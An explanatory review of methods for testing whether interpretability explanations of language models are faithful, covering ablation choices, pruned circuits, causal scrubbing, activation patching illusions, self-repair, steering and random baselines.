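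Other changes also affected the score. It fell when they ablated every token position and, with whole heads, when they took replacement values from other texts instead of averages. It was higher for sentences that introduce the two names in one order than in the other. It also rose when the average used for mean ablation included more prompts. They add, in a post of the same title, that averaging over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the 87%. Their explanation is that an average over so few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas a smoother average only removes information.

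The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 4.0 / 4.5, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their data too. Their percentages for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. An average near 100% may therefore combine prompts on which the circuit overshoots with others on which it fails, so Miller and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst cases.

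Two ablation methods can lead to different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer whose circuit is known because software compiled it from a short program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so under that method the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was based on the same kind of ablation as the search. The ablation method partly determines what a faithfulness score measures, so scores from different methods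 can't be compared.

### Models trained to have small circuits

One way to obtain small circuits is to train a model that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

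The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The search, called pruning, learns which nodes to keep and freezes all others at their average over the training data. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

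The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model writes.

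Another circuit, which closes a list with "]" or a list nested inside another with "]]", led to a prediction that could have failed. In this circuit, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, the model can tell the two kinds of list apart after 10 tokens, when the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two open brackets and 0.1 for a flat list with one. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has also dropped to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket.

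The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list also led it to the wrong answer, as expected from the circuit. These results are better evidence than a faithfulness score because they come from the unpruned model on inputs that were not used in pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same mechanism, or long lists may be hard for small models.

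Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The approach uses sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

### Whether a pruned circuit matches the model

Pruning looks for a small set of nodes that performs a task, but it does not check that these nodes do the same thing in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced OpenAI's main result. He then tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after "when rita went to the woods". Pruning found a circuit of about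 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took more nodes, but the 30-node circuit cannot explain a behaviour that the model was never trained to show.

Drori also compared nodes before and after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the full model, but negative on female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked without that focus, which the full model relies on, because the remaining nodes responded only to names.

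Such differences can change what a circuit predicts. In another task, the model completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either from the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. He ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the second name and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule.

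Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output, may be part of the explanation. Suppose the stream has length 10 in the full model, with a component of 2 in favour of "she", and pruning reduces the length to 1 and the component to 0.5. After both streams are rescaled to length 1, the component is 0.2 in the full model and 0.5 in the pruned one, so the weaker signal has become the stronger one. When Drori kept the rescaling factors at their full-model values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This did not fully solve the problem, and in one model the circuits generalised worse.

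Mean ablation can make a circuit look better than it is, because pruning searches through an enormous number of ablations for one with a low loss. Gao and colleagues argued that this is unlikely, since pushing a model into unusual states should harm performance far more often than help it. That is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but pruning can find the rare exceptions.

Drori's results do not show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. He used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and he thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. He also says that his criticism applies to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) supports this distinction by testing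 single weights without pruning. A language model described the places in a text where a weight matters. The description passed if keeping the weight only in those places undid at least 75% of the harm from ablating it everywhere, and keeping it only in all other places undid at most 25%. On new text, about 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to describe, though most of them still failed.

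### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary faithfulness test leaves the features in the set at their exact original values. If the "plural noun" feature also carries information about spelling, that information stays in the model and helps the set pass. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, is a stricter test that also checks whether each part represents what it is supposed to.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. For example, a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should do no harm:

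- A part can take its value from any other input on which its step has the same result. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its value from (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers exceed 3. B cannot, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.
- An irrelevant part, such as C, can take its value from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, choosing new random inputs at each step. It repeats this many times and averages the metric. If the average is much worse than the original model's, the explanation is missing something that matters. For the explanation to hold in the agreement example, the value of the plural feature after "teachers" would have to be interchangeable with its value after "children" or "cars".

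Redwood Research replaces a part's values with values from other real inputs because the claim under test is usually that the part carries no relevant information about the current input. Zero and mean ablation also remove the part's normal variation, which the rest of the model may depend on.

Passing the test does not prove an explanation right, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The test checks only that a part groups the inputs in the proposed way. If a feature distinguishes singular from plural nouns, the labels "plural" and "singular" imply the same replacements, so both would pass.

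A circuit can also fail for several reasons. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. They tried replacing each node's range of values with just two, "on" and "off", which worked for some tasks but not reliably. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A two-level explanation would fail there even if it named the right node. They also tested the nodes they had treated as irrelevant. In early experiments, giving these nodes values from random texts impaired the circuits much more than freezing them at their averages. This is a more serious failure, since it suggests that some of those nodes matter.

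### Ablating any combination of the remaining parts

Ablating everything outside the set at once can miss parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose m = 2 + p − q, where p and q are both 3. Ablating both to zero leaves m at 2, so both seem irrelevant. But ablating only p lowers m to −1, and ablating only q raises it to 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly irrelevant parts is ablated, fully or partly.

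They illustrate the need for this with an obviously worthless explanation. It has a separate component for each text in the training data, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is declared irrelevant to all others. If all the irrelevant components are ablated together, the remaining one always reproduces the model's output. Yet the components are just a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works. The explanation fails the stricter test because leaving in a few components that belong to other texts would disturb the output. When explanations of single texts pass the test, researchers can also combine them into an explanation of many texts, since parts that matter for one text don't disturb the output on another.

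There are too many combinations of ablations to try them all. Bushnaq and colleagues sample some at random and search for harmful ones with an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the ablations step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. They tested this on a language model with 67 million parameters, splitting its weight matrices, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token.

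With random ablations of the other pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. When only the pieces that mattered were left, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. These increases look small, but the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The adversary did far more damage:

| Steps of adversarial search | Difference from the original output (KL divergence) |
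|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. At 160 steps or more, the supposedly irrelevant pieces can clearly wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their explanation is less robust than they would like, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a powerful enough adversary can add up faint, random interference from parts that really are inactive. How much robustness to demand is an open question, and they suggest considering which ablations somebody would realistically perform.

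A comment on Drori's post recommends the same test for pruned circuits, except that the adversary must choose a single ablation for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any one text. A circuit that works only because the ablated nodes cancel out should fail this test.

### What passes through the error terms

Attribution graphs, the explanations that Ameisen and colleagues produce at Anthropic, also need error terms. Each graph traces one output on one prompt through the features of a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaces that model's MLP layers without any correction, the resulting model predicts the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. The researchers therefore add error nodes to each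 graph to make up the difference exactly. Because the output then matches by construction, the match is not evidence for the explanation, which should be judged instead by how much of the output depends on the error nodes.

To measure this, they take the absolute strength of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections. If the matrix A contains the scaled connections, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

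B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In a small example, the output gets 0.9 of its input from a feature and 0.1 from an error node. The feature gets 0.7 of its own input from a word in the prompt and 0.3 from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, here 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the output more:

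(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9) = 0.81.

Despite its name, this score involves no ablation and does not measure completeness in the sense defined earlier.

For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. When they simplify a graph and count the deleted nodes as errors, the completeness score falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. They did not score the even simpler diagrams in their text, because those leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem".

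A graph can score well even if the model itself works differently, so Ameisen and colleagues checked for this with interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change to the graph's version of the model and to the original, the results were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged more and more in later layers.

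The scores also don't measure how the model directs its attention, because the method holds attention fixed. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that earlier word.

Cross-layer features can also make a computation look shorter than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. A post on the same work reports evidence of the effect in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe a possible case. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed a path through seven successive Copenhagen features,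 which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Merging steps can raise the replacement score, because errors can enter at every step. If each step loses 10% of the influence to errors, a seven-step path retains 48%, while a merged one-step path retains 90% even if the model takes all seven steps.

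## How an intervention can succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A patch can produce the right answer through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model uses the patched feature, which is a false positive. A false negative can occur when a researcher ablates a feature that the model does use, but the answer stays the same because something else supplies the same information. The feature then seems not to matter.

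### Patches that open an unused route

Patching a single direction replaces the activation vector's component along that direction with its value from another text and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the model does not use the direction. The misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the two texts but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant part, which could change the output but has the same value on both texts. Because the patch moves the activation along the combined direction, the difference in the disconnected part also changes the dormant part, which then affects the output.

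Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with vectors of three numbers, which can stand for the agreement case. The output is h₂ + h₃, and a higher value favours "are".

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "The teachers" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, "The teacher" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after the patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The patch copies A's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B. That component is (2 + 0)/√2 = √2 for A and 0 for B, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0). The output rises to 1, exactly as for A. But the model normally produces this output through h₃, which is still 0. The patch raises the output by adding half of the difference in h₁, which the output ignores, to h₂, which is 0 on both texts. Patching h₁ alone would give (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0, and patching h₂ alone would change nothing.

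A feature from a sparse autoencoder could also have this direction. If its encoder read h₁, the feature would be active on plural nouns and inactive on singular ones, and steering with it would promote "are". The feature would pass both a test of its label and a patching test, even though the model does not use it.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neurons' activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

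They tested this on prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple, which GPT-2 small should complete with the name that appears only once. The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. To find a direction for this information, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran the search on the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and on the residual stream after that layer. Then they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone.

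| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the values at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, although that part does nothing by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contain no learned information about names.

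The direction in the residual stream is their success case. It kept its effect when the unread part was removed, although the split between read and unread parts is approximate here because it counts only what three important attention heads read. The direction was also close to the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the position signal write to this direction. Since every update at a token's position goes through the residual stream, the signal could not bypass the patch.

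The misleading pattern also appeared in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" along a direction in an MLP layer could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching the whole layer, or patching along the direction without its disconnected part, had almost no effect. A related method, ROME, rewrites a fact by adding a simple correction to one MLP weight matrix. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's corrections with changes along single directions. Without the disconnected part, these changes achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

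### The reply from the developers of the search method

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that sound explanations can fail the same test because real representations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore.

The example above illustrates their main argument. The output adds h₂ and h₃ equally, so it responds only to movement along (0, 1, 1). The true direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part along that line, (0, ½, ½), and a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −½, ½). Patching A into B using only the first part gives an output of 0.5 instead of 1, so the true direction seems to lose half its effect. In Wu and colleagues' version, h₂ has twice the weight and the loss is 80%.

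This calculation depends on leaving (0, ½, ½) at its original length, which is below 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 1, so the true direction passes. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the mismatch larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this.) The misleading direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output lies on the same line. An example with only one output number therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that in their toy network, rotating the coordinates swaps the true and misleading directions. In GPT-2 the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions, so the parts that affect later layers can differ from one direction to another.

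Wu and colleagues also think that the observed cases result from choices in training and evaluation. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can show a large effect when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, that counts as a fall of about 50%. The real case is less extreme. The model preferred the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a fall of 47% on this measure would bring that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components share the signal, so three contributions of this size would change the answer.

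The objection is stronger against the experiment on facts. The search trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may only produce one particular answer. The experiment on names does not have this flaw, since it used new names, places and sentence templates for testing.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, patching the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, while patching the MLP layer changed it in 4%. Both groups therefore agree that the model does not store the position signal in that MLP layer. They disagree about whether a 47% effect there would have misled anyone. It could have misled a researcher who measured only the difference in scores, but not one who also counted changed answers.

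The exchange does not refute the arithmetic, which shows that a patch can reproduce an answer without using the model's own route. A disconnected part does not by itself refute a feature, but it is a warning sign if the direction stops working without that part. Another warning sign is a direction that works much better than the whole component containing it. To test for the problem, researchers can patch the two parts and the whole component separately, on texts that were not used in the search. They can also check which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it.

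#### Searches that find planted routes

To measure how readily a search finds unused routes, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models. Each route begins with a unit that computes

ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at zero in ordinary runs and becomes active only if an intervention pushes x further along u. Switching the planted routes off shows exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

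In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that". Three kinds of planted route push individual neurons out of their usual range. When DAS trained on a model with these routes, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the main directions that carry the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8–26% of the "he" or "she" cases, mostly through planted routes.

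The planted routes were built to work, so these figures do not estimate how common such routes are in ordinary models. They do show that a high success rate is weak evidence if a search optimised the direction for that success. On GPT-2 small, a penalty for moving later layers away from their normal activations cut the share of successes that depended on planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Even with the penalty, the restricted search's remaining successes on this task still came almost entirely from planted routes.

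### Redundant features

The simplest false negatives occur when two features carry the same information, as in the earlier model m = 4 · max(a, b) − 2. In "These teachers", a could represent a plural noun and b a plural determiner such as "these". Ablating either feature alone leaves m at 2, and ablating both lowers it to −2, so a researcher who ablates features one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating the noun feature changes m by 0 if the determiner feature is present and by −4 if the determiner feature has already been ablated, so the noun feature's effect has no single value.

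If ablating either of two features alone has no effect, but patching either one into a run on a singular opening restores the behaviour, the two are probably redundant. Ablating both together confirms this. Researchers can't try every combination, so it makes sense to start with features that have similar labels or tend to be active on the same texts. Texts that mark the plural only once, such as "The teachers", would also expose the noun feature's role.

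### Later components that make up for an ablation

In the determiner example, each feature does the same thing whether or not the other is present. But sometimes ablating one component changes the output of a later one, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, so it might be expected to encourage backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the model's most likely token.

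Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the output with the full effect of ablating it. If an attention head adds 3.0 to m directly but ablating it lowers m by only 1.0, later components have made up the other 2.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads across general text, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete, noisy and varied between heads. Multiplying an ablation score by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for self-repair.

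Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components do not respond to damage at all. Suppose a feature adds 3.0 to m, and a later neuron subtracts 1.0 whenever the feature is active, so that m is 2.0. Ablating the feature removes the 3.0 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 1.0, so m falls by only 2.0. This smaller drop can look as if the neuron had added 1.0 to compensate for the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a neuron a counterweight.

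A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they varied the signal in steps. Four models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. The strength λ of the signal in the one or two most important neurons was 1 in the original run, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 at the partner's value. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line,

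E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two new ones fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's task with the names, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

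This is good evidence that much self-repair is already present in the intact model. It does not rule out true backups, because three of those ten heads did not fit and the main experiments cover only one task with a one-word answer. Some smooth curves would have fitted the intermediate strengths about as well as a line.

Zero ablation can miss the midpoint on this scale. Suppose a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is twice as far past the midpoint as the partner's value. On the false statement it gives λ = +2, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Mean ablation comes closer to the midpoint on average, but can still miss it for individual pairs.

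An ablation effect well below the direct contribution suggests self-repair. Holding the later components at their original values during the ablation stops them from compensating, so m falls by the full 3.0 in the counterweight example. Ablating the later component in the intact model helps to distinguish a counterweight, whose removal raises m, from an inactive backup, whose removal leaves m unchanged.

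### Words that keep their rank after an ablation

Redundancy can also occur within a single layer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated these features, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, the score fell significantly more than after ablating random features of similar strength.

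They also measured "recovery". A word counts as recovered if its rank among all possible tokens is no worse than twice its rank before the ablation, or if its rank is 5 or better.

| Model | Dictionary | Features whose word recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (one layer) | res-jb | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 91% |
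| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 96% |

For most features in models other than GPT-2 small, the word roughly kept its rank. "Recovery" is a misleading name for this, because Cho and colleagues calculated the rank from the residual stream of the layer they had just edited, before any later layer could undo the edit's effect. Most likely, other features in the same layer, or the reconstruction error, still identified the word.

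Ablating a feature can lower a word's score without changing its rank, so the feature would look dispensable if judged by rank alone. For example, if a word's score falls from 12.0 to 11.7 and the runner-up has 11.0, the word stays in first place. In a direct check on the LlamaScope dictionaries, ablation lowered the word's score for 88% of the features, but nearly all the words kept their rank.

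Cho and colleagues attribute the high recovery rates under LlamaScope to the way its dictionaries were trained. Their abstract compares the families "on the same base model", but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, and they tested the other dictionaries only on other models. The difference in recovery rates could therefore come from the models. The one comparison that isolated the type of autoencoder, in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, showed a much smaller difference.

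The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter, but the early ablations disturbed the intermediate layers more. An early feature can therefore look unimportant at the output even though much of the network depends on it. A drop in the word's score without a change in its rank suggests this kind of redundancy. The remedy is to report the score and rank at both the edited layer and the final output, and to ablate all the features for the same word together.

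### Steering shows control, not the mechanism

Steering can mislead in the same way as the patch in the three-number example. Joshi and colleagues discuss a case in which changing a model's activations makes it refuse requests. The experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researchers have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

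An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason if many vectors have the same effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. Because these vectors were much larger than the natural changes in the activations, the study compared them with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task scored 0.82 on a normalised scale of effect, while four comparison vectors scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, but three vectors that were supposed to do something else scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector scored only 0.18, so a comparison with random vectors alone would have made the intended vector look specific.

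The study also changed the output labels while keeping the task the same. In the agreement example, a researcher could ask a model to write "X" for a plural subject and "Y" for a singular one, and then swap the two letters. A vector that changes the grammatical number the model represents should promote "X" before the swap and "Y" after it, while a vector that only promotes "X" will do so both times. In the experiment, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. Even the apparently specific vector in Llama may therefore have acted on the answers and not on the model's representation of the task.

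If a steering effect stays the same when the labels are changed, this suggests that the vector controls the output without changing the proposed variable. Researchers can test whether the effect is specific to that vector by comparing it with others of equal length, including ones that are meaningful for other tasks. Steering remains just as useful for someone who only wants to change the output.

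### Edits that leave the normal range

Patching, ablation and steering can create activations that no real text produces. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such activations across a wide range of methods. They call the divergence harmless if it does not affect the conclusion and pernicious if it does, for instance by activating a hidden pathway in the network that makes the hypothesis seem confirmed.

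Large edits are risky because a network may behave differently outside the range of values that occurred in training. Suppose a feature a lies between 0 and 4 on all real texts, and m = a + 5 · max(0, a − 4). Within the normal range, m rises by 1 for each unit of a. Steering a to 6 gives m = 16, whereas the normal trend would give 6. Most of the effect comes from a term that is zero on every real text.

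Even a patch that uses only values from real activations can combine them in an unusual way. In the three-number example, (2, 0, 0) takes h₁ from A and the rest from B, so each number is normal, but no text produces all three together. This departure is harmless because the output does not depend on h₁. Moving B to (0, 1, 0) is pernicious because it raises the output through h₂. Both edited vectors are equally far from a normal activation: (2, 0, 0) is 1 away from A, and (0, 1, 0) is 1 away from B. A researcher therefore cannot use distance from normal activations to tell which edit is the problem.

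Liu and Chen confirmed this with their planted routes. They measured how often a detector scored a success that depended on a planted route as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but two common measures of distance at the place of the edit were right only 21–46% of the time on the "he" or "she" task. Edits that succeeded through planted routes usually produced activations closer to normal than edits that succeeded genuinely, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger a route.

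A test further along in the model worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. If most of the effect disappears, the intervention depended on abnormal activity. This test ranked the pairs correctly 82–100% of the time when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their range. In the three larger models, it was correct only 39–70% of the time when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar normal patterns helped in only some of those cases.

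In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions with standard methods, including ordinary patching and DAS. It flagged far more, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement, when Liu and Chen ran a DAS search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The flagged successes are only candidates, since nobody knows the true route, and self-repair during the test could exaggerate how much an intervention depends on abnormal activity.

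The low rate for standard methods is reassuring about individual neurons, but it provides almost no evidence about abnormal combinations, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed in range. A sudden change in the effect as an edit grows is the easiest sign of trouble to see. Researchers can look for it by testing several edit strengths, starting within the feature's natural range, and using replacement values from real texts. They should then repeat any successful edit with the later neurons confined to their normal ranges.

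## Comparing the features with random, alternative and neuron-level explanations

A score for labelled features is informative only when compared with baselines tested in the same way on the same texts. Suppose ten labelled features preserve 75% of a model's subject–verb agreement when a researcher ablates everything else. If ten random features from the same dictionary preserve 5%, the choice of features matters. But if the best ten directions from a dictionary of random vectors preserve 70%, directions chosen from random vectors work nearly as well, and the labels explain very little.

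The baseline also needs to go through the same selection process as the features. A researcher who ranks 16,384 features by their effects and keeps the top ten has selected them for high scores, so comparing them with ten features drawn at random is unfair. A fairer baseline is a whole dictionary of random directions, ranked and selected in the same way, because a few of those thousands of directions will score well on almost any behaviour by chance.

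### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built rivals of this kind. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and then trained three handicapped versions on the same 500 million tokens:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature's direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
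- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random. The decoder and the activation threshold learn.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The label test is a form of detection that uses equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate the feature. Probing picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text and trains a classifier on it. For editing, the researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The editing score is the average of the success rates on the attribute that should change and on those that should stay the same.

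Each headline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. The full results for one type of autoencoder look less even:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
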